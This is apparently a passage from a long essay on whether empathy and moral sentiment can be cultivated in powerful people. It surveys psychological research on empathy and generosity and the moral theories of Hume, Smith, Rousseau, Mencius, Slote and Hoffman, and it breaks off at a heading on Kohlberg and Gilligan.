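# Empathy and the powerful: whether moral sentiment can be cultivated in elites, and what follows for leaders in technology

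## What empathy, compassion and moral sentiment mean

Empathy covers several ways people come to know, share or care about what others feel. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether morality comes from it, and psychologists have spent much of the past hundred years trying to measure it. Ministers, billionaires and heads of large companies make decisions that affect thousands or millions of people they will never meet, so it matters whether they care about those people, whether anyone can get them to care more, and whether caring more would improve their decisions.

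Suppose three executives each lay off a worker. The first weeps with him. The second doesn't cry, but understands exactly what the worker fears, such as the mortgage and the conversation at home that evening, and uses that to get him to sign a waiver for very little money. The third feels nothing in particular and pays the worker a year's salary. People would ordinarily call the first executive empathetic and not the third, though most workers would rather have the year's salary.

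In August 2022, Braden Wallake, who ran an Ohio marketing agency called HyperSocial, wrote on LinkedIn about laying off employees and ended the post with a photograph of himself in tears. The post received more than 30,000 likes (Prakash, 2022, *'Crying CEO' says he loves his employees*). Wallake wanted people to see that not every chief executive is "cold-hearted" (Axios, 2022, *Crying CEO selfie goes viral on LinkedIn, sparks debate on messaging*). His tears may have been shared grief, concern for the people leaving, or misery at having had to do something horrible. We can't tell which from the photograph, but psychologists have a separate name for each.

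### The kinds of empathy

Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels, because that person feels it. In emotional contagion, by contrast, a feeling such as panic can spread through a crowd without anyone noticing whose it was first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, empathy proper requires knowing that the feeling started in another person and keeping attention on that person. When attention shifts back to oneself, the result is personal distress, a self-focused discomfort at another person's trouble. An executive in that state may want the meeting to end more than she wants to help.

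Perspective-taking, which many psychologists call cognitive empathy, is working out what another person thinks, wants or feels, without necessarily sharing any of it. The shrewd executive is good at this. Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, had 152 MBA students bargain in pairs over the sale of a petrol station. The most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller could accept, so a pair could agree only by finding some extra term, such as a job for the seller later on. Buyers whom the researchers told to think about the seller's thoughts and interests closed a deal 76 percent of the time. Buyers told to imagine the seller's feelings managed 54 percent, and buyers told to concentrate on their own role 39 percent. (With so few pairs, chance could account for the gap between 76 and 54.)

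In a further exercise, a negotiation over a job offer, recruiters who took the candidate's perspective earned more points than recruiters who focused only on their own role (6,220 against 5,515). Their candidates also did better (5,930 against 5,446). The experiment shows that understanding the other side helps, but the recruiters did not gain by exploiting the candidates. To exploit someone, the shrewd executive must also not mind harming them.

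Compassion is concern for another's welfare that moves one to help, and it doesn't require sharing the other's feeling. Psychologists often call it empathic concern. Daniel Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) treats parental care as its prototype. If Batson is right, tenderness towards strangers should depend much more on their resemblance to one's children than on their resemblance to oneself. Differences between leaders' lives and those of the people they affect would then be less of an obstacle to compassion.

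Moral sentiment is a broader category than any of these. A moral sentiment is a feeling of approval or disapproval, or of concern for others, that serves as a source of moral judgement or motive. Indignation at a cheat is a moral sentiment, but not a compassionate one. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement ultimately rests on such feelings and not on reason alone. If they asked the generous executive why she paid, they would expect to find some faint distaste for treating people shabbily. Their opponents can accept the reason she gives.

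### Why Hume and Smith wrote "sympathy"

David Hume and Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scots who gave sentimentalism its classic form, never wrote "empathy" because English did not yet have the word. They used "sympathy" to mean roughly the process through which one person comes to share another's feelings. Hume wrote that "the minds of men are mirrors to one another", and Smith added an imagined onlooker, the impartial spectator, to correct sympathy's bias. The word already had several meanings, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* lists agreement, pity, compassion and the transmission of feeling among them. Philosophers today often use "sympathy" for concern alone, so a modern reader can easily mistake Hume's account of how feelings pass between people for an account of kindness.

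The word "empathy" dates from the first decade of the twentieth century, when the psychologists James Ward at Cambridge and Edward Titchener at Cornell used it to translate *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", a German term from the theory of art. *Empathy in Translation* (Lanzoni, 2012) shows that Titchener's laboratory used the word for projecting imagined movements and feelings into an object, not for understanding other minds. The philosopher Theodor Lipps, whose *Einfühlung* Titchener had in mind, had already extended the idea to people, arguing that we see anger in a face because we inwardly imitate it.

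### A quarrel partly about a word

Researchers still disagree about whether compassion is part of empathy or a rival to it. Zaki (2020), a psychologist at Stanford, defines empathy as "a suite of distinct but interrelated processes" that includes concern, while critics usually mean only affective empathy. Khalid and Dickert (2022), in *Empathy at the Gates*, trace much of the dispute to this mismatch. A critic who says empathy misleads and a defender who says it helps can both be right, because they are using the word differently. The meaning can also shift within a single article. Galinsky and colleagues measured "empathy" with a questionnaire about feeling sorry for people in trouble, which is compassion, and then induced "empathy" by asking buyers to imagine a seller's emotions, which is closer to perspective-taking.

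Researchers disagree about whether people have to share others' feelings before they can care about them. If they do, anyone who wants kinder officials must first get them to feel what others feel. Jordan, Amir and Bloom (2016), in *Are empathy and concern psychologically distinct?*, wrote questionnaire scales for feeling what others feel and compared them with a measure of concern. Answers about the two fell into separate clusters. Concern predicted cooperative and altruistic behaviour, while shared feeling either did not predict such behaviour or predicted slightly less of it. Paul Bloom, the best-known critic of empathy, argues for "rational compassion", which keeps the concern but bases decisions on reasoning about consequences. Volk, Brazil and Dane found much the same pattern in adolescents' self-reports, where caring was more closely associated with helping than sharing or understanding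 feelings was.

These results support the critics on the narrow point that concern and shared feeling are different things, but they don't show that concern comes easily. Khalid and Dickert cite an experiment in which people found compassion for strangers more tiring than empathy, the reverse of what Bloom's argument would suggest. Questionnaire scores also predict little. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) compared students' personality and empathy scores with their donations to a charity collector. Empathic concern was the only empathy scale reliably linked to giving, and the link was weak. No trait they measured had a correlation with donations above 0.13, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

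### Who counts as an elite

Elites are people whose decisions bind or strongly affect many others, through office, wealth or control of a company. They include senior officials and legislators, the very rich, chief executives, and founders who still control the firms they started. These people have less in common than the word implies. A civil servant may have risen by examination and answers to a minister, while an heir may never have managed anybody. A board can dismiss a hired chief executive but can do very little about a founder who holds most of the votes. If power changes people, the effect presumably depends on particulars such as how long they have held it, how secure their position is and how far they are from the consequences of their decisions, so a result about one group can only suggest what might be true of another.

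Students, the usual subjects of experiments, are even less like technology leaders. *From the Field to the Lab* compared laboratory volunteers with the wider population and found that the volunteers were more likely to act in their own interest when giving cost them something. The laboratory students, all economics majors, also responded more to the chance of gain than students of other subjects did. Nearly all the causal evidence about concern for others among people with power comes from students, officials and managers, and hardly any comes from people who run technology companies.

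### Three questions that come apart

Discussions of empathetic leaders usually mix three questions. Does power or wealth weaken concern for others? Can that concern be cultivated in people who already hold power? Would empathy guide them well?

Empathy can mislead a leader even when power has not hardened her and training has made her more compassionate. Suppose a health minister is still caring after ten years in office, and becomes more so after her ministry runs a course in which officials spend time with patients. The parents of a child with a rare disease then visit her. She shares their anguish and pays for the child's treatment with money from a vaccination programme that would have saved dozens of other children.

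Her successor might be the opposite case. Ten years in office have made him callous and no course changes him, while colleagues who still care about patients run better hospitals than he does. The sensible remedy in his case is to choose ministers differently or move them on sooner. Proof that power dulls concern is therefore not enough to justify sending anyone on a course. Even if a course does increase concern, its graduates may not govern better.

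### Measuring generosity

Much of the evidence on the first two of these questions comes from the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player money, and that player decides, usually anonymously, how much to give a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish player would keep everything, so researchers read a gift as a sign of regard for the other person. When Wang and Navarro-Martinez ran the standard version with €5, students gave away €1.38 on average, and a quarter gave nothing.

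The dictator game is a weak predictor of generosity elsewhere. Wang and Navarro-Martinez paid students €15 in small change and sent them home across a square where an assistant was collecting for charity. The correlation between gifts in the standard game and gifts in the square was 0.21. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers made the game more like the square, with a charity as recipient, money the student had earned and a face-to-face request. Weeks later the same students received an email about volunteering, and their interest in it had a correlation of only 0.02 with what they had given in the square. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, had already pooled earlier comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.14 between games and behaviour outside the laboratory. So if rich people keep more in a dictator game, that is weak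 evidence about how they treat their staff, and generosity may not be a single trait.

Effect sizes put results like these on a common scale. For a difference between two groups the usual measure is Cohen's d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of individuals around their average. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020), in *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, combined dictator games with 15,016 players and found that women gave 4 percentage points more of the stake than men, a d of 0.16. The standard deviation was therefore about 25 points, six times the gap between the sexes. The average difference is real, but knowing a player's sex barely helps predict what that player will give. The correlation r measures associations and runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts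 for, so an r of 0.21 corresponds to about 4 percent. With groups of equal size, a d of 0.16 converts to an r of roughly 0.08.

### Telling cause from coincidence

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lot who receives a treatment, so the groups differ at the start only by chance and any later difference is probably due to the treatment. *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* (Cantiani, van Beest and Erle, 2025) shows why random assignment matters. In an earlier bargaining game about sharing truck space, players who reported more perspective-taking had earned more money. Cantiani and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,446 people, focusing on the players with the largest cargo, whom smaller players often shut out of deals. They told a random half of these players to consider the others' point of view. The instructed players proposed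 broader partnerships and made more generous offers, as the earlier perspective-takers had, but they did not earn more. Perhaps people who take others' perspectives unprompted have some other skill that helps them earn more, or perhaps the instruction works only on those who follow it, for which the researchers found some support.

Researchers often cannot assign people to groups at random; they cannot, for example, choose which children grow up rich. In a natural experiment, they instead look for an event or rule outside their control that sorted people in a way close to chance, such as an admission cut-off that let in one applicant and shut out another with nearly the same marks. The method works only if the sorting really was close to chance, which readers have to judge case by case.

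Replication means repeating a study with new people to see whether the result holds. Cantiani and colleagues replicated half of the results they tested. An easier check is to reanalyse the existing data. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public record of such checks, describes how Zhang and Ortmann did this with a large pooled analysis of dictator games. Most of the analysis held up, but the original had found that letting the dictator also take money from the other player made no significant difference, and the reanalysis found that it did.

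Each kind of evidence has a different weakness. Laboratory experiments can establish causes, but the power they give people is mild and lasts minutes. Surveys and donation records cover people with real wealth, but don't show whether money changed them or a certain sort of person got rich. A randomized trial can show that a course changed the officials who took it, but only for as long as the researchers kept checking. Natural experiments can show the effects of things no researcher could impose, such as attending one school rather than another as a child, provided the sorting was fair. Studies of chief executives have the right subjects, but usually have to infer traits such as humility (an accurate sense of one's limits, with readiness to accept correction) from a distance. Case studies of single companies offer the most detail about motives, but whoever picked the cases generally knew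 how they ended.

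## Hume, Smith and Mencius on sympathy as the basis of morals

David Hume and Adam Smith were friends who both based morality on sympathy but disagreed about how it works. About two thousand years earlier, the Confucian philosopher Mencius (also written Mengzi) travelled between the courts of China, trying to persuade kings to show their subjects the compassion they already showed elsewhere. All three thought that concern for others comes naturally to people, including rulers. They disagreed about why rulers so often fail to feel it for their subjects, and the remedy depends on which explanation is right.

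### Hume: how a feeling passes between people

Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), divided the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations and emotions as we feel them, and ideas are the fainter copies we use in thinking. The pain of a burn is an impression, and the thought of it the next day is an idea. Hume held that the two differ only in force and liveliness, so an idea that became lively enough would turn into the feeling itself.

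Hume thought that in sympathy, an idea of another person's feeling becomes the feeling itself. Suppose a colleague comes out of a meeting grey in the face and answers in monosyllables. You can't observe her misery, only its effects, so you infer it from them and form an idea of it. That idea grows livelier until you are miserable too. In *Of the love of fame*, the chapter where he sets this out, Hume adds that the change can happen too quickly for the person to notice the steps.

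Hume thinks this extra liveliness comes from the self. We are always vividly aware of ourselves, and some of that vividness carries over to whatever we connect with ourselves. We make these connections through resemblance, nearness, and cause and effect, which for Hume includes kinship. All human beings are alike enough to feel some sympathy for one another. We feel it more easily for people who share our country, language or temperament, and the feelings of people far away have little influence on us.

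Hume's evidence was everyday observation. Men of good family who had lost their money, he noticed, often left home to do menial work among strangers. Their relatives still despised them, and now the strangers did too, yet the men found this easier to bear. Hume concluded that contempt hurts most when it comes from people who are both kin and close by, and that splitting the two weakens it. (Moving away may also just have spared them daily reminders of their old lives.)

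On this account, sympathy is partial by nature, in kind people as well as selfish ones. A ruler is badly placed to sympathize with his subjects, because most of them are distant strangers whose lives are nothing like his.

Hume thought that sympathy also explains moral approval. We approve of a generous character because we share the pleasure of the people who benefit from it. Sympathy weakens with distance, but Hume observed that moral approval does not, since we approve equally of the same qualities whether we find them in China or in England. He explained in Book 3 of the *Treatise* that we learn to judge from a "general point of view", setting aside our own connection with a person and considering how his character affects those who deal with him. We correct our eyesight in the same way when we judge that a friend walking away stays the same size. We also have a practical reason to judge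 character from this general view, since people who each judged from their own position could hardly discuss anyone's character.

The correction works better on judgements than on feelings. In Hume's example, a diligent servant may stir more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus, the Roman who killed Caesar to save the republic, but the master would not call the servant the better man. Hume admitted that our feelings don't always follow our judgements. A king could therefore sincerely condemn a famine policy and feel almost nothing about the famine. Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to assume that every politician is a knave, so he was not relying on kings' feelings.

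### Smith: changing places

Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we have no direct experience of what other people feel. Even if our own brother were on the rack, we could not sense what he suffers. We can only imagine ourselves in his place and feel a weaker version of what we think we would feel there. The onlooker responds more to the situation than to the sufferer's visible emotion, and so may feel something the sufferer does not. A man who has lost his reason may laugh and sing contentedly while the onlooker grieves for him. Smith treated such cases as ordinary, whereas Hume, who had noticed them earlier, explained them by habit, arguing that we know what feeling usually goes with such a misfortune and our imagination supplies it.

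In the terms of the previous section, Hume's sympathy is close to affective empathy, while Smith's begins with perspective-taking and ends in a feeling. On Hume's account a ruler needs to see people's faces, but on Smith's he could in principle sympathize with someone he has never seen, if he knows enough about that person's circumstances to imagine them correctly. A ruler who has never been short of money may imagine those circumstances badly.

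Smith held that sympathy is also how we judge other people's feelings, "by their concord or dissonance with our own". We imagine ourselves in the other person's situation and compare what we would feel with what he shows. If a man rages because his dinner is ten minutes late, we find that we would not be enraged in his place, and we think him ridiculous. He can tell, and if he wants our fellow-feeling he has to lower his anger to a level we can share.

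We learn to judge ourselves in the same way. Smith wrote that a person who had grown up entirely alone could no more think about the beauty of his own character than about the beauty of his own face. Other people's reactions provide the mirror he would need. In time we learn to imagine the reactions of an onlooker who knows the facts and has no stake in them. Smith calls this onlooker the impartial spectator, or "the man within the breast".

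### The earthquake and the little finger

In his best-known passage, Smith tests what this imagined onlooker does that sympathy can't. He asks how a humane man in Europe would take the news that an earthquake had swallowed up the empire of China. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on the uncertainty of life, perhaps speculate about the effect on European trade, and then go back to his business or pleasure as if nothing had happened. But if he were to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight. *Adam Smith and the Chinese Earthquake* notes that Smith was writing less than a decade after the Lisbon earthquake. His example concerns what news alone can make a stranger feel.

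So far this is Hume's point about distance, but Smith then asks whether the man would sacrifice a hundred million people he had never seen to save his finger, and replies that human nature is horrified by the thought. The man's feelings are still badly out of proportion, yet he would not act on them. Smith says the man is restrained by "reason, principle, conscience" rather than by benevolence, which he calls a "feeble spark". This is the impartial spectator, who tells the man that he is only one of the multitude and no better than anyone else in it. He acts less from love of mankind than from "the love of what is honourable and noble".

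The passage is awkward for anyone who wants to improve leaders by enlarging their sympathies, because Smith thought the attempt mostly futile. He mocked moralists who reproach us with our happiness while others are in misery, and said that grief for people we can neither serve nor hurt only makes us wretched and does them no good. He asked, "To what purpose should we trouble ourselves about the world in the moon?" This argument gives little excuse to a minister or the head of a large company, though, because they can both serve and hurt people on the other side of the world. Their interests are tied up with those of strangers, and Smith thought conscience was needed in such cases.

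### What rank does to the mirror

Smith thinks conscience depends on the company of other people. A small child has little reason to control itself because its protectors indulge it. At school it meets equals who won't, and it learns to lower its passions to what they will put up with. Smith calls this "the great school of self-command". Adults still need such company, because conscience, which he calls "the man within the breast", often falls asleep and needs a real spectator to wake it, preferably one who is not especially sympathetic.

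High rank takes a person out of that school. Smith advises the prosperous not to spend their time with friends and flatterers who hope to profit from their good fortune, but to seek out people who don't depend on them. He particularly recommends the company of former superiors, though they may well be rude. He says our moral sentiments are never so liable to corruption as when the partial spectator is close at hand and the impartial one is far away. He applies this to nations at war and political factions as well as to individuals. An ambassador who dupes a foreign minister wins applause at home, because he cares only about the opinion of his own side.

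Smith added a chapter on rank to the final edition, which appeared in 1790, the year he died. *Of the Corruption of Our Moral Sentiments* calls the disposition to admire the rich and powerful, and to despise or neglect the poor, "the great and most universal cause" of that corruption. It mainly corrupts the admirers, who give wealth the respect that only wisdom and virtue deserve, and copy the vices of the great because those vices are fashionable. But their admiration also harms the rich, who learn nothing about their faults when everyone approves of them. Hume had remarked that a rich man's pleasure in his possessions spreads to the people who look at him, whose esteem then adds to his pleasure.

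Smith thought the corruption starts before anyone reaches the top. In middling occupations, success depends on the good opinion of neighbours and equals, and nobody is powerful enough to be above the law, so honesty usually pays. At court, promotion depends on the favour of proud and ignorant superiors, and flattery often does better than ability. Smith tells of the Duke of Sully, an old minister whom Louis XIII called in for advice. When the courtiers smirked at his unfashionable appearance, Sully remarked that the king's father used to send the buffoons out of the room before consulting him. Smith adds that the ambitious man tells himself the splendour of his future position will cover up whatever he did to reach it. If Smith is right, some of the callousness of powerful people develops during their rise, and experiments on power would not detect it.

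Smith thought that danger and injury teach self-command rather than kindness, and that people who are themselves at ease are best able to attend to the distress of others. In war, he argued, a soldier whose duty repeatedly forbids him to show mercy learns, for his own peace of mind, to "make light of" the misfortunes he causes. An executive who has to close a site every year is in a similar position, and may well become harder without becoming greedier.

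### The man of system

Another passage from the last edition concerns leaders who set out to do good. Smith wrote that in times of political upheaval, public spirit often begins in real fellow-feeling for people's hardships, but a "spirit of system" tends to mix with it and often inflames it into fanaticism. The man of system falls in love with the beauty of his plan and won't give up any part of it. He imagines that he can arrange the members of a society as easily as a hand arranges pieces on a chessboard, and forgets that in society every piece has "a principle of motion of its own". Society runs smoothly if people want to go where the plan sends them, but otherwise the result is misery and disorder.

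Smith contrasts him with a reformer moved by humanity alone. This reformer respects existing powers and privileges, even when he thinks some of them abusive, and tries persuasion. If he can't establish the best laws, he settles, like the Athenian lawgiver Solon, for the best the people will bear. Smith thought sovereign princes the most dangerous of all political theorists, since they never doubt their own judgement and see every obstacle to their will as a defect in the country. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy* connects this with Smith's unusual trust in the judgement of ordinary people and his suspicion of the "systems" by which intellectuals hoped to replace it.

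The man of system may well have started out compassionate, but he lacks the habit of imagining how his plan looks to the people living under it and the humility to think that they might be right. Elsewhere in the book, Smith treats humanity and public spirit as separate qualities, neither of which reliably brings the other. He thought Peter the Great of Russia had a great deal of public spirit and hardly any humanity, while the good-natured James I of Britain had a great deal of humanity and hardly any public spirit.

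### Rousseau: why kings have no pity

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, writing three years after Smith's first edition, gave a blunter explanation. In *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, he asks why kings have no pity for their subjects, and answers that they never expect to be ordinary men. The rich are hard on the poor because they have no fear of becoming poor. Behind this is a general maxim: we pity in others only those misfortunes from which we don't think ourselves exempt. Rousseau contrasted European nobles with the Turks, whom he thought kinder to the needy because, under an arbitrary government, a man who was rich today might be begging tomorrow. (This was a traveller's generalization, and he offered no other evidence for it.)

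Rousseau therefore wants a tutor to teach a well-born boy that birth, health and riches are all precarious, and to show him people who have fallen from positions like his own. He also noticed that we pity people according to how much we think they feel, so the rich excuse their lack of pity by persuading themselves that the poor are too dull to feel much.

Smith's theory counts against Rousseau's maxim. Smith pointed out that a man may sympathize with a woman in childbirth, though he can never expect to suffer her pains himself. If Smith is right, pity doesn't require fear for oneself, though such fear could still help a great deal. On Smith's account, a ruler might sympathize with the poor if he took the trouble to imagine their lives, but Rousseau's point is that a man with nothing to fear has little reason to do so.

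### The king and the ox

In the fourth century BCE, King Xuan of the state of Qi wanted to rule all of China and asked Mencius what sort of power that required. Mencius told him to protect the people. When the king wondered whether he was capable of it, Mencius repeated a story he had heard from an attendant, which Brys quotes at length in *The Epistemology of Mengzian Extension*. The king had been sitting in his hall when a man led an ox past to be slaughtered so that its blood could consecrate a bell. The king told him to spare it because he couldn't bear its frightened look, like that of an innocent person going to execution. He didn't want to give up the ceremony, so he told the man to use a sheep instead.

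When King Xuan of Qi spared an ox from sacrifice and had a sheep killed instead, his subjects thought he was being stingy. Mencius told him that he had simply been unable to bear the animal's suffering, and that a heart like this was enough to make him a true king. He had pitied the ox and not the sheep because he had seen only the ox. Hume made the same point about nearness two thousand years later. Mencius adds that a gentleman keeps away from the kitchen, since he can't bear to eat the meat of animals whose cries he has heard. *Temptation in Mengzi 1A7* (2024) treats the nobleman's susceptibility to compassion in this passage as a drawback that comes with his virtue. Keeping away from the kitchen is also an uncomfortable precedent, since a king who finds poverty upsetting could keep away from the poor.

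Mencius urged the king to "extend" to his people the kindness he already showed animals. He asked whether the king would believe a man who claimed he could lift a hundred *jun* but not a feather, or see the tip of a hair but not a cartload of firewood. The king said he would not. Mencius thought kindness to people was easier than kindness to animals, so the king was able to protect his people but was failing to act. He recommended specific measures: mulberry trees on every household's plot so that people of fifty could wear silk, no interference with the farming seasons, enough livestock for the old to eat meat, and schools.

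The king's kindness did not extend very far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mencius held office in Qi and, when asked unofficially, agreed that invading the neighbouring state of Yan to restore order could be legitimate. Qi's army apparently killed many non-combatants and carried off spoils. Mencius protested that he had never encouraged that, and eventually resigned when it became clear that the ruler would adopt none of his reforms.

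### What "extending" a feeling means

Scholars still argue about what Mencius was asking the king to do. David Nivison, an American philosopher and historian of China, revived the question in 1980 by asking how seeing that two cases are alike could move anyone to act. The Chinese word for extending, *tui*, was also a technical term among the later Mohists, a rival school with an interest in logic. According to a discussion of *Analogical Reasoning* on Warp, Weft, and Way, a blog for scholars of Chinese philosophy, they used it for pushing an opponent from a case he accepts to one he refuses by pointing out what the two share. On this reading, Mencius shows the king that he is being inconsistent. The king accepts that the ox's undeserved suffering called for mercy, and his people are suffering undeservedly too, so he also owes them mercy.

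The logical reading accounts for the feather comparison and gives the king a reason to act today. But he could also become consistent by letting the next ox die, which Mencius plainly did not want. He might also accept the argument without any change in what he feels.

Many interpreters therefore take extension to mean coming to feel compassion in more cases. *Extending Kindness* (Brys, 2023) quotes David Wong as a clear example. Wong thinks Mencius is getting the king to relive what he felt for the ox in the hope that the feeling will "flow to the king's people". *Moral Sensitivity, Emotion-Based Theory of Ethics, and Confucian Moral Psychology* (Wang, 2022) reports that Wong sees reasoning and feeling as interwoven, with reflection making the feeling more intelligent and the feeling giving reflection its power to move us. This fits Mencius's view of moral growth, in which everyone starts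 with "sprouts" of virtue. As proof, he said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. But sprouts take time and tending to grow, and the king's subjects already needed food.

Kim (2022), in *Moral Extension and Emotional Cultivation in Mèngzǐ*, sets out the difficulty as three claims that conflict: the king must act at once, he must act out of compassion, and compassion takes a long time to cultivate. Kim gives up the second claim for beginners, though the ideal ruler would still act from compassion. Kim argues that the king's judgement that his people's plight is like the ox's can move him to relieve them before he feels much, and that acting on this judgement helps the feeling to grow.

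Waldemar Brys, a philosopher who has written several papers on the passage, thinks the whole argument about feelings is a mistake. He compares King Xuan to a cook who knows how to fry eggs and wants an omelette, but believes that omelettes are made by boiling. Making the cook keener to fry eggs would be beside the point, because he needs to learn that frying is how to make an omelette. Similarly, the king already wanted to rule China and was capable of kindness, but hadn't grasped that looking after his people was how to achieve that. King Hui of Liang, another ruler in the book, moved grain to famine districts and boasted of his efforts, while people starved in the streets because he did not know to open the granaries. Brys argues that a ruler can be full of kind feeling and still fail to do anything kind, so extending kindness must mean exercising an ability to act kindly.

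Brys goes further in *Action-Based Benevolence*. Mencius held that any ruler who keeps up the right policies for long enough will come to rule all of China, and that only a benevolent person can come to rule all of China. It follows that a ruler who keeps up those policies for long enough is benevolent, whatever he feels. By this standard, the executive in the previous section who paid the worker a year's salary but felt nothing in particular would count as benevolent.

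The logic is sound, but it rests on two sweeping statements that Mencius made while trying to persuade kings. He may have assumed that nobody would keep up such policies for years without caring about the people they served. It also seems strange to tell the king a story about his own pity if pity were irrelevant. Kim's reading fits the conversation better because it explains both the story and the urgency. Brys is still right that feeling is not enough, and King Hui is an example in Mencius's own text.

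### Slote: approval as empathy

The contemporary American philosopher Michael Slote has rebuilt Hume's theory so that approval is itself an empathic response. Hume's onlooker sympathizes with the people who benefit, but a comfortable house benefits people too, and nobody morally approves of a house. Hume could only say that the pleasure we take in a house feels different from moral approval. In *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010), Slote's onlooker empathizes with the person who acts. When that person acts out of warm concern for others, the onlooker feels warmed, and that warmth is moral approval. Cruelty or indifference leaves the onlooker with a chill, which is disapproval. A house has no feelings to empathize with, so it does not prompt moral approval.

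The main objection, which Hume also faced, is that people empathise more with some than with others, so a morality based on empathy will be partial too. Slote, whose fullest reply is in *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), accepts much of this. Most people think it worse to walk past a child drowning in front of them than to fail to send money that would save a child abroad, and empathy is stronger in the first case. He takes this match between moral judgement and empathy as evidence for his theory. He does not accept racial prejudice in the same way, because his standard is fully developed empathy, and a bigot's empathy is stunted.

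The reply works only if Slote can say which biases belong to fully developed empathy without first consulting our moral views, and it isn't clear that he can. Peter Singer, who devised the drowning-child example, would say that we are simply mistaken to excuse ourselves for not helping the distant child. The reply is weakest for people in office. A passer-by can reasonably give priority to the child in front of him, but a minister is responsible for all the children, most of whom she will never meet.

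Slote does apply his theory to government, saying that laws are just when they express empathic concern in the people who make and maintain them. Brys's Mencius reasons in almost the opposite direction, judging from the policies whether the ruler is benevolent. Slote could not call a decent pension law just if cynics had passed it to win an election, whereas Brys's Mencius would look at whether the old people were eating meat.

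### What each account predicts for rulers

The previous section imagined a health ministry that sends its officials to spend time with patients. The philosophers would expect different things of it.

Hume would expect hospital visits to have a narrow effect. The officials would feel more for the patients they met, especially those who resembled them, and the feeling would fade once they were back at their desks. To be fair to patients they never met, they would have to take the general point of view, which might change their decisions without changing their feelings much. Rousseau would expect more of hospital visits than of, say, a week in a poor district, because illness is one of the few misfortunes that rank doesn't prevent, so an official can easily picture himself in the next bed.

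Smith would be more interested in whom officials spent time with afterwards. Patients who depend on the ministry for treatment have good reason to be polite to its officials. He would put more faith in regular dealings with people who can safely contradict a minister, and would expect her to relapse when those dealings stopped. A founder whom no board can dismiss would be his hardest case, since such a person can avoid unfriendly spectators entirely.

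For Mencius, the visit would only arouse compassion, as the sight of the ox did in King Xuan. Somebody would still have to connect what the officials felt on the ward with the budget in front of them, and on Kim's reading the feeling would grow if they then acted on it. On Brys's reading, the course should teach officials which measures help patients, and it should be judged by what they go on to do. The course could fail on either reading, since Mencius did all he could with King Xuan and did not succeed.

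Slote's account is the least encouraging for anyone training adults. He relies on psychological research into how parents foster empathy in their children. If empathy develops mostly in childhood, a country that wants caring ministers would do better to choose them carefully than to send them on courses.

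## How psychologists think empathy and moral judgement develop

Slote took much of his psychology from Martin Hoffman of New York University, whose *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000) traces how concern for others develops, from the crying of newborn babies to an adult's anger about a famine. Hoffman defines empathy as having feelings that suit another person's situation rather than one's own. Smith's onlooker, who grieves for the contented madman, would count as empathetic by this definition.

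### Hoffman: from a baby's cry to concern for whole groups

Hoffman describes five ways in which another person's distress can upset us, three of which need no language. We copy the person's expression, and the movement of our own face gives us some of the feeling. A baby whose mother tenses with worry as she holds him learns to find a worried face upsetting. And the sight of someone's cut finger reminds us of cuts of our own. The other two ways take more thought. We can hear or read about a person's distress and picture it, or we can deliberately imagine being in that person's position. Words let us feel for people far away, but some of the feeling is lost because the sufferer has to describe it and the reader has to imagine the person from the description. The head of a large company learns about most of the people she affects through words, usually in a summary.

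Children's empathy changes as they come to understand that other people are separate from them. Newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry. Near the end of the first year, a child who sees another child fall may cry and go to his own mother for comfort. A few months later he tries to help by offering what would comfort him. He may, for example, fetch his own mother for a crying friend even though the friend's mother is in the room. From the age of two or three he begins to grasp that the friend has feelings and needs of her own. Later in childhood he can see that a person's life may be sad beyond the immediate situation, and eventually he can feel for a whole group, such as the poor.

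Hoffman relied heavily on anecdotes for the early stages, and some of the ages he gave look too late. Maayan Davidov, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues have since reported signs of concern in babies of eight to ten months. The order of the later stages matters more for this report, because concern for a group depends on ideas about how people live, and a person can go on acquiring those ideas for decades.

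In Hoffman's view, parents do most of their moral teaching just after a child has hurt someone. The most effective method is what he calls induction, in which the parent points to the victim and explains what the child did ("He's crying because you pushed him"). The child shares the victim's distress, realizes that he caused it, and feels guilty. The parent has to press hard enough to get the child's attention, but not so hard that he thinks only about being punished. After many such episodes, the child remembers the lesson but not who taught it. A rule such as "don't hurt people" then has a feeling attached to it, and he starts to feel guilty at the mere thought of harming someone.

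Studies of families tend to find that children are more considerate when their parents explain than when they threaten. Most of these studies are correlational, though, and parents may explain more to children who listen. If Hoffman is right, induction also needs someone with the standing to interrupt, and Smith thought people of high rank lose that kind of company.

### Two limits on empathy

Empathy usually grows with the victim's distress, but only up to a point. After that it gives way to personal distress, and the onlooker turns away or thinks about something else. Hoffman calls this over-arousal. In his chapter on empathy's limitations, he attributes the problem to empathy's dependence on how intense and noticeable the signs of distress are, and on the onlooker's relationship to the victim. That relationship produces the second limit, the bias Hume described towards people who are near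 us or like us.

Hoffman's remedy is to tie empathy to principles of justice, which stay the same when feelings grow stronger or weaker. He also suggests imagining someone close to us in the stranger's place, which is similar to what Mencius asked of King Xuan.

Most of this theory is about an onlooker who did nothing to cause the distress. Hoffman treats the innocent bystander's situation as the prototype of a moral encounter, though he discusses four other kinds, including one in which the onlooker has to choose which of several people to help. People in power are rarely bystanders, because they have often caused the harm or have to choose whom to help, and bias does the most damage when they have to choose.

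### Kohlberg's dilemmas and Gilligan's objection

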